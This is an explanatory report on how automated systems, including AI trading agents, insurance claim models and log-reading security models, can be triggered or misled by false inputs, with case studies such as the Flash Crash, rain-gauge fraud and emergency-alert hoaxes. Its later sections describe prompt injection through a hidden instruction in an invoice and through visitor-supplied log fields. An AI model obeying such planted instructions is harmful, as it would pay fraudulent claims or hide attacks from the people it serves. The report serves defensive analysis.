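Traders often estimate the effect of a large order with the square-root rule, which researchers have found to fit data from many markets reasonably well:

price change ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a one-day price change, and daily volume is the value of the shares traded in a day. The table applies the rule to two invented stocks, assuming each agent buys $16,000 of shares.

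| | Heavily traded stock | Thinly traded stock |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that buy | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Combined order | $160 million | $16 million |
| Daily volume | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Daily volatility | 2% | 4% |
| Calculation | 2% × √0.016 | 4% × √0.32 |
| Price change | about 0.25% | about 2.3% |

The thinly traded stock moves nine times as far as the heavily traded one, with a tenth as many agents. Even 150,000 agents, roughly the number of accounts Robinhood's customers had opened for agents by September, would move the heavily traded stock's price by only about 1%. Each agent would have to read the post, believe it and have $16,000 to spend.

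Because the price movement grows with the square root of the number of agents that act on the report, stopping some of them reduces it less than proportionally. If a defence protected half of the agents, the price would still move 71% as much as it would with no defence.

The rule also implies that the agents' owners pay more when many agents buy at once. One agent buying alone in the thinly traded stock would raise the price by about 0.07%, adding at most $11 to the cost of a $16,000 order. When 1,000 agents buy together, the last ones pay about 2.3% more than the starting price, or roughly $360 extra each. An attacker who already owns the stock can sell to them at the higher price until someone denies the story.

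All of these examples involve false good news, because any agent with cash can buy. False bad news may produce a smaller order, since an agent can sell only shares it owns unless its broker allows short selling. A false report of an arrest would therefore do the most damage to a stock that many agents already hold.

### Why seconds matter

Researchers worked out the square-root rule mainly from large orders that traders split into small pieces and spread over hours or days, which gave new buyers and sellers time to arrive between the pieces. But agents that react to the same post might all trade within a minute.

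American exchanges are open 390 minutes a day. In the thinly traded stock, about $128,000 of shares changes hands in an average minute, so a $16 million order equals about two hours of normal trading. If the order arrives all at once, it will use up the shares on offer near the current price, and the rest will be filled at much higher prices. Even in the heavily traded stock, a $160 million order equals about six minutes of normal trading. If the agents act together, the rule's estimates of 0.25% and 2.3% are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

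Other programs can then make the move larger. Wang and Saxena describe how programs that follow trends might treat the jump as genuine and join in, and how a falling price can set off stop-loss orders. The two did not simulate this, because their agent's trades had no effect on prices. The best evidence on such feedback comes from a crash in 2010.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. No false report started the crash, and no language model was involved. The CFTC and the SEC reconstructed the crash in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

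Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. Its program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours, using some manual trading and programs that took price and time into account.

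High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts but did not want to keep them, so they soon began selling too. They traded the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to hold them. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell 900 in the next, and if the traders' reselling raised the count to 30,000, it would aim to sell 2,700.

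Meanwhile other buyers withdrew, and waiting orders to buy the futures fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic stop paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise.

Individual shares kept falling for longer. Many market makers' systems had paused automatically after the sudden price moves so that staff could check for errors and decide how much risk to take. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no genuine buyers. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their level moments earlier, some at a cent or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

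*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) analyses the futures trades and finds that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. They did not start the crash, but they normally held at most a few thousand contracts at a time, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko had been the CFTC's chief economist, so the paper is not wholly independent confirmation of the official account.

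Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was also manipulating the market that day. He later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and American prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash. Researchers disagree about how much difference he made.

Liquidity depends on how others react to the selling. The $4.1 billion sale would probably have been manageable over five hours. If thousands of agents read the same false report and enough of them sell within the same few minutes, they can recreate the faster sale without any single large seller.

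### Do language models follow the crowd?

Some of the best experimental evidence points the other way. Economists call it "herding" when traders ignore their own information and copy others. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment that two other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four models.

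The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each privately receives a white or blue signal, which points to the correct value 70% of the time, and also sees the price and the earlier trades. They trade one at a time, and purchases raise the price while sales lower it.

The models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions in one version and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. They traded in the same direction regardless of their signal in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when they did, they traded against the crowd.

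The models' written reasoning helps explain this. Most of them ignored the earlier trades and valued the asset from their own signal, at 0.7 × 100 = 70 after a good signal and 0.3 × 100 = 30 after a bad one. In one session, the price had dropped to 15.52 after a run of sales. An agent with a bad signal bought anyway because it valued the asset at 30, without considering that the earlier sellers had probably received bad signals too.

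The models acted less independently once Hansen and Lee told them when copying others would be profitable. With this information, they herded in 47% of decisions in the version with the 97% result. A firm that tunes its agents for profit might therefore bring back some herding.

But the low rate of herding offers little protection against a false report. In the experiment, every trader draws a separate signal, so when one is wrong, others are usually right. A false report gives everyone the same wrong signal, so agents that trust their own information over the crowd will all make the same trade without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee did not study correlation from shared models, which Lee (2026) lists separately from herding in a later presentation.

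In one variation, they made red the good signal and green the bad one, contrary to the usual association. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then bought on every bad signal and sold on every good one, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. If a market had been full of agents using the older model, they would all have made the same mistake. All four models tested are now old, so the result shows that such a shared error is possible, but not how common it is today.

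Simulated markets also give mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most models kept prices close to the asset's real value in an experiment where people usually produce bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that prices in such experiments may stay stable because the agents are so similar, since traders with different strategies can destabilise a market by reacting to one another. Using a variety of models therefore does not guarantee stability.

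The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a simulation of up to 1,000 agents in which optimistic beliefs spread and inflated a bubble. It also cites evidence that models copy analysts' ratings when these appear in their input. This is closer to a shared false report than Hansen and Lee's private signals are. No study in the survey measured herding among agents trading in live markets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that no experiment has tested whether agents rely on one another more during a crisis.

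### What central banks have measured

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set out the main scenario in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). It warned that trading firms might take increasingly similar positions if they relied on a few shared models or data sets. In a crisis, they might then all sell at once and deepen the fall in prices. The committee did not estimate how likely this was, and noted that autonomous AI trading did not yet seem to be widespread.

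The same publication cites two findings from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). More than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI, though patents reflect what firms are developing rather than how they trade. When the IMF asked people in the industry about generative AI in capital markets, the risk they named most often was herding and market concentration, but this measures opinion.

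The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had warned in 2024 that firms' use of the same models could make markets more correlated. But it also said, and the Bank repeats, that AI could make investors' holdings less alike by helping investment managers tailor portfolios to each client. In October 2025 the FSB published a report on how authorities can monitor the adoption of AI, and in June 2026 it began consulting on sound practices for firms.

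According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system, but the committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. Robinhood's customers began opening accounts for agents in May, after that assessment.

Correlated selling can make a price move worse without causing a crash, as happened in one case that the record does not link to AI. After war broke out in the Middle East, some hedge funds abandoned positions that many of them shared in British government bonds. They cut their net borrowing against those bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. Their sales added to the rise in bond yields, but the market continued to function.

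Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank was working on simulations of when AI trading agents would herd. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), she named the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub and Germany's central bank as partners. She also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

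Breeden suggested that the simulations could test market-wide stops for crashes caused by faulty AI models. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because buyers came back. After a false report, the agents would still have the same story in their feeds when such a short pause ended.

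## Can tampered data trigger insurance payouts and other settlements?

Some automatic systems pay out whenever a measurement crosses a threshold, so someone who can change the measurement can trigger a payment directly. By contrast, someone who posts a false story about a company makes money only if enough traders or programs act on it. The clearest cases of tampering involve rain gauges, a thermometer and the price of a digital token, and none depended on AI. Insurers now also use AI on ordinary claims, where the evidence is mostly photographs and documents.

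### How rainfall becomes a payment

Parametric insurance pays when a measured index crosses a threshold, without anyone assessing the actual loss, which makes it quicker and cheaper to run than ordinary insurance. The US government supports such a scheme for ranchers who depend on rain to grow grass and hay. It covered 98 million acres in 2018 and 291 million a few years later, according to The Colorado Sun.

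The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Summary Overview of Rainfall Index Insurance plan for Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage* (2024) explains how the plan turns weather readings into a rainfall index. The plan uses a grid of squares about 17 miles across. Each day the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) estimates the rain over a whole square by interpolating between readings from at least four weather stations near its centre. The index compares the total for a two-month period with the average since 1948, so an index of 60 means 60% of the average.

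The rancher chooses a coverage level, usually between 70% and 90%, which sets the trigger. At 90% the trigger is an index of 90. If the index ends up lower, the policy pays a share of the amount insured for those two months:

payment share = (trigger − index) ÷ trigger

The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index Plan Common Policy* pays out when the rainfall index falls below a trigger. The share of the insured amount it pays is the gap between the two, divided by the trigger. With a trigger of 90, a true index of 95 pays nothing. If someone falsifies the readings so that the index comes out at 60, the policy pays (90 − 60) ÷ 90, or a third of the insured amount.

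*Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage (PRF) Rainfall Index*, from the crop insurer NAU Country, gives an example that multiplies a base value of $9.60 an acre by 90% coverage and a 120% protection factor to get about $10.37 of cover an acre. At that rate, a rancher with 10,000 acres who puts half the year's cover on the two months in question has about $51,800 insured for those months. The false index of 60 would pay out about $17,300 of that.

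Nobody inspects the pasture, so a rancher can receive a payment even if the grass grew well, or may get nothing even if it died. The weather data normally goes unquestioned too, because the agency treats it as "conclusively presumed to be accurate". Under the 2021 edition of the policy, the agency changes a published index only if NOAA reports an error in writing, the head of the agency agrees, and less than a year has passed.

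Insurers have up to 60 days after publication to pay, which leaves far more time for an independent check than a trading program does, but the rules don't require one.

### Cake pans over the rain gauges

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, who farmed near Springfield in southeastern Colorado, had insurance of this kind. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and others stopped rain gauges in the area from recording rain, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado). Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, or detached and tipped over the bucket that collected the rain. Jagers usually laid a blade from a disc harrow over a gauge in the town of Lamar. Some of the gauges belonged to NOAA.

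Many of these gauges hold a small bucket that tips when it fills, and each tip sends a signal for a hundredth of an inch of rain. A covered gauge sends no signal, just as on a dry day, so the conspirators didn't have to break into a computer or forge a number. The false zero passed into NOAA's estimate for the square, then the index, then the payment formula.

Because each estimate draws on at least four stations, blocking one gauge has a limited effect. The table assumes that the estimate is a simple average of four stations, that each should have shown 95, and that the trigger is 90. NOAA's actual method is more complicated, and the stations can change from day to day.

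| Gauges blocked for the whole period | Index | Share of insured amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 0% |
| One | 71 | 21% |
| Two | 48 | 47% |
| Three | 24 | 74% |

In this example, blocking one gauge would have been enough to trigger a payment, but blocking more would have paid much more. That may be why the conspirators worked across a wide area. According to The Colorado Sun, repair crews reported more than a dozen damaged or covered gauges in Colorado and Kansas through April 2017.

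Weather staff had noticed storm clouds passing over stations that recorded nothing, and at first thought the gauges were faulty. Jennifer Stark, who ran the regional weather office, had never seen a case of tampering and said it hadn't occurred to her staff that people were doing it. Fraud investigators at the Department of Agriculture had seen warning signs in the insurance claims and contacted her office in early 2017. The repair tickets looked like evidence of a crime only after the two groups shared what they had seen.

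The conspirators had still collected about $3 million by the end of June. The repair tickets were a little like Knight Capital's 97 emails, since they went to people who had no reason to connect the problem with money and no power to stop a payment.

A false index also triggers payouts to everyone insured in the same square. Investigators had to take care not to accuse neighbours who had received money without knowing the drought was invented.

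Much of the later evidence came from Mark Fox, a farmhand who had covered gauges himself. He first extorted money from Esch for his silence, then became a whistleblower in a lawsuit filed in December 2020. Fox said the tampering went back to at least 2010, but time limits on prosecution restricted the case to 2016 and 2017. He died in 2023 after escaping from jail, and his estate was due to receive about $500,000 from the settlement.

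Esch and Jagers agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle the civil claims. They also pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the court ordered them to pay $3.1 million in restitution, for a total of $6.6 million. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six.

### A thermometer in Paris

The rainfall scheme at least draws on several stations. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, used a single station at Charles de Gaulle Airport to settle bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day. The station belongs to Météo-France, the French weather service.

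On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026 the station recorded sudden jumps of 4°C and 5°C, as Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes. On the second evening the temperature had already peaked at 18.8°C and begun to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. (Euronews (2026) dates this second jump to 19 April, but that was the day Polymarket changed stations.)

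One anonymous trader bet $119 that the day's high would pass 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The profit was about 180 times the stake, so other bettors must have thought the outcome almost impossible. A bet like this rewards tampering most when the false reading is least believable. The rainfall policy also pays more for a more extreme reading, but only up to the insured amount.

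DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that an account less than a month old had won nearly $14,000 on the 6 April jump. Bets on the two days' contracts totalled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount for Paris that month.

Météo-France examined the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system, citing physical findings on one instrument as well as the data. No other station nearby had recorded the temperature jump, which is strong evidence against a natural cause. People on betting forums speculated that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter. A winning bet doesn't prove that the bettor touched the thermometer.

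Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who was among the first to report the readings, was watching the station because his company certifies weather data for parametric insurance and has clients at the airport. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same station's data for take-offs and landings, so someone trying to win a bet could have interfered with much more important decisions. None of the reports describes any effect on flights.

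On 19 April, Polymarket replaced the suspect station with one at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but the bets still depended on a single site. There was no sign that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026).

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to France's national office for combating cybercrime. The French gambling regulator, ANJ, reported this in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), published on 17 July, and wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". No arrest or charge appears to have been made public. On 16 July, ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket, mainly because it advertises gambling that is illegal in France. Polymarket announced in August that it was challenging the block in court,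 according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026). That case is about access to the website and won't determine who, if anyone, heated the sensor.

### How a false price released $110 million

A price is also a measurement, and people can change it by trading. Mango Markets was a trading and lending service that ran on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. Customers could borrow digital assets by depositing others as collateral. Software valued the collateral at current prices and released the loan without a person's approval.

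In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million out of Mango Markets. He traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, and then borrowed against contracts whose value rose with that price.

In a simpler, invented example, a lender's program automatically lends customers up to half the value of their collateral. A customer with 100 million tokens worth 4 cents each has $4 million of collateral and can borrow $2 million. If he drives the price up to 40 cents, the program values the same tokens at $40 million and lets him borrow $20 million. If he borrows the full amount and the price then falls back to 4 cents, the lender holds $4 million of tokens against a $20 million loan, and the customer has no financial reason to repay it.

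The program calculates correctly, and the higher price is a market price, since trades took place at it. But a price produced by the borrower's own trades isn't independent evidence of what the tokens are worth. Similarly, in the bank fraud Anderson and Needham described, the cash machine relied on evidence from the criminal's own card.

### Can a program be deceived in law?

Eisenberg called his actions a successful and legal trading strategy, but a New York jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud, which involves obtaining money by deception through electronic communications. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains his two grounds for doing so separately.

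The judge vacated Eisenberg's commodities fraud and manipulation convictions because he had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had not linked his trading closely enough to New York. The judge did so without deciding that the conduct was lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that this left the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute those charges again.

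The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no evidence of a false statement. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the ruling. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that a customer who pressed "borrow" had promised to repay anything. Prosecutors argued that pressing the button implied that the collateral was valuable. The judge replied that the platform measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

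The quoted passages depend heavily on what Mango had not written down. A service whose terms required repayment and banned price manipulation would have given prosecutors a much better case. The law firm WeirFoulds gives a broader summary, that Eisenberg could not have made false representations to Mango because its contract was automated. If that were the rule, operators of automatic systems would have reason to worry, because deceiving their systems in this way could not count as fraud.

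WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out another limit of the ruling. A platform's software may define what its users can expect of one another, but the judge did not apply that reasoning to Eisenberg's trades on other platforms, which he assessed by their effect on the wider market. So the ruling does not make it legal to manipulate a price whenever a program accepts the result.

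Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also argued that a blockchain lender is not a special case, because banks use programs to approve loans too, and because people controlled Mango's software and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

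Other defendants have already tried to use the acquittal. Prosecutors accuse James Peraire-Bueno and his brother of tricking software into revealing other traders' orders. In a 2026 hearing described in DL News' *Court dispatch*, James's lawyer cited the acquittal in an argument over whether a proposed transaction amounts to a promise.

The other two cases avoid much of this difficulty. The government's civil case against the Colorado farmers relied partly on a law against knowingly making false reports to influence the federal crop insurer. Météo-France's complaint alleges interference with a data processing system, which seems to require proof that someone tampered with the machine, not that anyone believed a lie. Neither law would have fitted Eisenberg's case easily, because he changed the market price that Mango's software used, not the software itself.

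### AI and ordinary insurance claims

In most insurance, unlike parametric insurance, a customer sends in a description of the loss, photographs, invoices or medical records, and the insurer decides whether to pay. AI systems increasingly process this material first.

The reinsurer Swiss Re handles more than 40,000 corporate claims a year. Its ClaimsGenAI system sorts incoming documents, extracts useful facts and flags possible irregularities, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. The system raised more than 1,000 alerts in its first year. Allianz Partners, a travel and health insurer, has used AI to cut claim processing time from days to minutes. People oversee the systems at both companies, and Swiss Re says that people keep the authority to decide.

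So in these examples, the decisions that software makes alone are mostly preliminary ones about which documents matter and which claims look suspicious. Elsewhere, property and car insurers use AI to assess photographs of accidents and estimate what a claim will cost, and health insurers use it when deciding claims and approving treatment in advance. A survey by American state insurance regulators found that 92% of health insurers and 88% of car insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it. These figures combine actual use with interest, and they don't measure how often insurers pay claims without a person's approval.

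A claimant could use information injection by adding a dent to a photograph of a car, so that a model overestimates the repair cost. An invoice could also contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to treat the claim as routine, hidden from human readers.

Either attack could succeed even where a person makes the final decision. If the model summarises a 200-page file and reports nothing unusual, the claims handler may approve the payment without opening the invoice. The attacker then only needs to keep the model from flagging the claim. Phoning the garage would give the handler an independent check.

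There is good evidence that criminals use AI to produce false evidence for health claims. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 American enforcement operation involving foreign fraudsters who had used AI to fake recordings of patients consenting to services. The operation covered $1.17 billion in fraudulent telemedicine and genetic testing claims, some of which may have had nothing to do with the recordings. In a separate case, the Justice Department acted against Troy Health, which had used its own AI platform to enrol more than 300 people in Medicare plans in one day without their consent.

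The recordings were false evidence, and at Troy Health the company itself was using the AI, so neither case is a confirmed theft by hostile text. Amador Medina and colleagues also had ChatGPT fill in the standard American medical claim form with invented data, which shows how easy it is to produce a plausible claim. They did not submit the claim, so they did not test whether an insurer's software would pay it. The paper's figures for the growth of deepfake fraud, including a 475% annual rise in voice-cloning attacks on insurers, come from companies that sell security products and deserve some caution.

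According to Amador Medina and colleagues, health insurers have held back from fully automating claims processing partly because it could pay fraudulent claims as quickly as honest ones. Suppose a car insurer lets a program pay for any repair under $2,000 if one model classifies the photograph as genuine and another classifies the invoice as normal. Both models depend on evidence from the claimant, so neither provides an independent check. One false claim would cost the insurer less than $2,000, but 500 of them could cost nearly $1 million before anyone reviews the pattern.

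American regulators are still working out how to examine these systems. As of March 2026, 12 states were testing a tool for assessing how insurers use and govern AI, with full adoption expected that autumn.

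## Can attackers set off alarms and automatic security responses?

A false alarm can interrupt television programmes in several states or lock employees out of their accounts, though unlike a false rain reading, it usually pays nobody. In the United States, hackers, a radio show and a state employee have all set off false public alerts. Only the hackers' alerts were attacks, and none of the cases depended on AI.

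### How one station's alert triggers the next

The Emergency Alert System lets the president and thousands of federal, state and local authorities interrupt radio and television with warnings. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, describes two routes for these alerts in *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026).

On the older route, each station's equipment monitors other stations. An alert begins with audible tones that encode the type of emergency, the area affected and when the alert expires. If the area matches one the station has programmed, the equipment broadcasts the alert to the station's audience. Stations monitoring that one then do the same, forming what the FCC calls a daisy chain.

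On the newer route, stations receive alerts over the internet from a system run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). These alerts can carry a digital signature, a code that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether anyone has changed it since.

A receiving station's equipment can compare an alert's area with the station's settings, its times with the station's clock, and the alert itself with alerts already received. It can also verify the signature on a signed internet alert, but it cannot check whether a tornado or missile is really coming. McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, told the Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the system does not give broadcasters discretion to question an alert.

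Stations relay alerts without checking them because a tornado warning would arrive too late if every station had to telephone the weather service first. But this puts nearly all the responsibility on whoever issues the alert. If an alert passes through five stations and none of them tests it against outside evidence, the coupling depth at the fifth is at least five.

### The zombie alert of February 2013

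At 2:33 p.m. on 11 February 2013, emergency tones interrupted a talk show on KRTV, a television station in Great Falls, Montana. A distorted voice then announced that the dead were rising from their graves, according to TV Technology's *EAS System Target of Undead Prank*. A law firm's note, *FCC Issues EAS Security Warning* (2013), counted ten television stations in five states that broadcast the hoax.

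This was an attack. In a statement, FCC chairman Carr (2026) described it as a cyberattack by people who had got into alerting equipment protected by default factory passwords. The president of Michigan's broadcasters' association also blamed unchanged passwords in MPR News' *Hacked alert systems warn of zombies* (2013). Police had made no arrests at that point.

Unlike someone who posts a false story for a trading agent to read, these attackers broke into a system. But they only needed to control the alerting equipment, because it is designed to interrupt programmes. The next day the FCC told every station to change its passwords and put the equipment behind a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from the internet. It also asked stations to check the equipment's queue for more false alerts.

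### The radio show of October 2014

On the morning of 24 October 2014, the radio host Bobby Bones complained on air that a test of the alert system had interrupted a World Series baseball game. His programme then played a recording of alert tones from the first nationwide test, held on 9 November 2011, and the tones contained the code for a national emergency. Stations' equipment gives that code priority over all other programming so that the president can address the country.

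The show went out on 82 country music stations. Equipment at some other stations detected the code, treated it as a message from the president and retransmitted it. More stations picked it up from them, and false alerts spread through several states, although no attack had taken place. The FCC's *iHeartCommunications, Inc* (2015), a settlement with the company that owned the show's distributor, treats this as a broadcaster's misuse of the tones.

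The recording was almost three years old, and its tones included the date 9 November. Equipment with a "strict time" setting could detect that this wasn't the current date, but some stations had not turned the setting on. The setting compares the alert's date with the station's own clock, which makes it an independent check, but a narrow one. It doesn't stop a newly made false alert with the right date, and it might miss an old recording replayed on its anniversary, because the tones do not include the year.

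iHeart admitted the violation and paid a $1 million penalty. It also had to turn on strict time at all its stations by August 2015 and try to remove alert tones from its stored audio.

### Is authentication in place in 2026?

FCC rules limit but don't eliminate attackers' ability to set off emergency alerts. In 2018 the FCC applied the lesson of the radio show to all stations. Under rules that took effect in August 2019, stations must reject over-the-air alerts whose times fall outside set limits and internet alerts with an invalid signature. A station that learns it has broadcast a false alert must also tell the FCC within 24 hours, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*.

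Basic security improved more slowly. In 2022 REC Networks, which represents small broadcasters, told the FCC it had found 730 servers where anyone on the internet could reach the password screen of a station's alerting device. In a nationwide test the following year, about 23% of devices had outdated software or no longer received regular updates. In 2025 attackers took over poorly secured equipment at several radio stations and broadcast alert tones, an offensive song and promotional material, and successful attacks continued into 2026.

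In June 2026, after years of urging stations to secure their equipment, the FCC made the basic steps compulsory. Stations must replace default passwords with ones of at least 15 characters (or use an equally secure method), install security updates promptly and restrict remote access with a firewall or similar measure. The rules took effect on 29 September (Federal Register, 2026). Six days earlier, Hormell (2026) reported in *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes* that new guidance had narrowed which equipment the password rule covers.

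These measures make it harder to take over a station's equipment, but they don't let the next station check whether an alert is genuine. The FCC is looking at signatures for that purpose, and the situation differs depending on the route an alert takes.

| Route | Signature rules in force | What the FCC did in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Stations must reject an invalid signature but may broadcast an alert with none | Proposed that stations reject unsigned alerts |
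| Over the air, station to station | None | Asked whether signatures would be practical |

On the internet route, stations may accept a forged alert that has no signature, even though they reject one with a bad signature. The FCC left this gap open in 2018 because many state and local authorities were not yet signing their alerts. More than 2,000 authorities now use FEMA's system, which requires signatures. The main objection to closing the gap is that stations might reject genuine alerts, but in the 2023 test only 23 of 20,682 participants reported a problem with the signature. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal yet.

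Signing the over-the-air tones is much harder. The equipment sends data slowly, as sound. An advisory group calculated in 2018 that a typical signature would add 8.6 seconds, so if every station had to sign the alert again before passing it on, five relays would add about 43 seconds. Stations would also need to renew their lists of valid keys over the internet. The FCC keeps the over-the-air route partly because it still works when the internet fails, so a signature that depended on the internet could block genuine warnings in the disasters the route is meant for.

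Mobile phone alerts use a separate system. The FCC knows of no successful attack on it and did not extend the new security rules to it.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during a drill, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The recording that started the drill contained the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also "this is not a drill", and the employee later said he had believed the threat was real. He chose the live alert template from a menu. According to the FCC, the software asked whether he was sure, and he confirmed.

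The confirmation step didn't catch the error because the person confirming had made it. He thought a missile was coming, and the prompt gave him no new evidence. His supervisor might have corrected him but was out of the room, having assumed that the previous shift would run the drill.

The agency had no rule requiring a second person to approve a live alert. McGinnis argued that such a rule would have prevented the mistake, since nobody else on duty thought the attack was real. That is probably right, but only because the colleagues had heard the word "exercise" themselves. According to Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, the agency now requires two people to approve every test and live alert.

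Most stations relayed the warning within seconds, but a few did not because their equipment was not set to forward it automatically. McGinnis treated this as a fault that was being fixed. That makes sense for a real missile, but on that morning the setting spared some audiences a false alarm.

The correction was far slower. The agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert systems, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency's checklist for the drill had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert.

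Stronger authentication would not have helped, because the alert came from an authorised employee using the official software and would have carried a valid signature.

### Programs that block accounts and addresses

Companies use detectors that watch logins, network traffic and files for signs of a break-in. When a detector raises an alarm, a response program may disable an account, block an internet address or disconnect a computer from the network. Speed matters because an intruder with a stolen password can copy a lot of data before anyone on the security team looks at the alarm.

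Such a program can do considerable harm even when no attacker is trying to set it off. Suppose a company has 100,000 logins a day, and intruders make 10 of them. Its detector flags 99% of the intruders' logins and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. It would raise about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. If a program blocked every flagged login, about 99% of the logins it blocked would be legitimate, even though the detector seems very accurate.

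An attacker can deliberately set off a security response by supplying the evidence that triggers it. For example, many login systems temporarily lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop strangers from guessing. A stranger can therefore lock out the real owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose, without getting into the account. The system correctly detects suspicious activity, but its response blocks the owner.

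Blocking addresses has a similar weakness. Everyone in an office may share one internet address, so blocking one person cuts off the rest. Some network messages also carry a return address that the sender fills in and nobody confirms. If the detector trusts that address, an attacker can forge messages that make a supplier or payment service look like the source of the attack, and the company's own defences will cut off a business it depends on.

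One independent check is to send a reply to the claimed address and wait for an answer, because a forger elsewhere normally won't receive the reply. An answer confirms where the messages came from, but not whether someone else controls the computer at that address.

False alarms can also hide a real one. Suppose a security team can examine 200 alarms a day and usually gets 150. On the day of a break-in, an attacker sets off enough false alarms to bring the total to 5,000. If the team cannot tell the alarms apart and examines 200 at random, it has a 4% chance of examining the one raised by the break-in.

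Automatic responses aren't limited by how many alerts people can read, but each false alarm may block a legitimate user. After enough complaints, the operator may raise the detector's threshold or switch off the response, and the attacker's next move may go unnoticed. The FCC similarly worried that false tones, like those in the radio show, teach people to ignore real emergencies.

### Language models that read security logs

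Language models can take over part of this work. A security log records events such as login attempts, including who made each one, from where and when. A model can read thousands of entries, group those that seem related and write a summary for the security team. If the model also has tools, it can itself disable an account or block a network address.

Outsiders write part of what such a model reads. When a login fails, the log may record the username as the visitor typed it. A web server's log usually includes the page the visitor requested and the name sent by the visitor's software. The log also contains details that the company's own server generated, such as the time. A model that receives all of this as one block of text may not distinguish what the visitor supplied from what the server generated.

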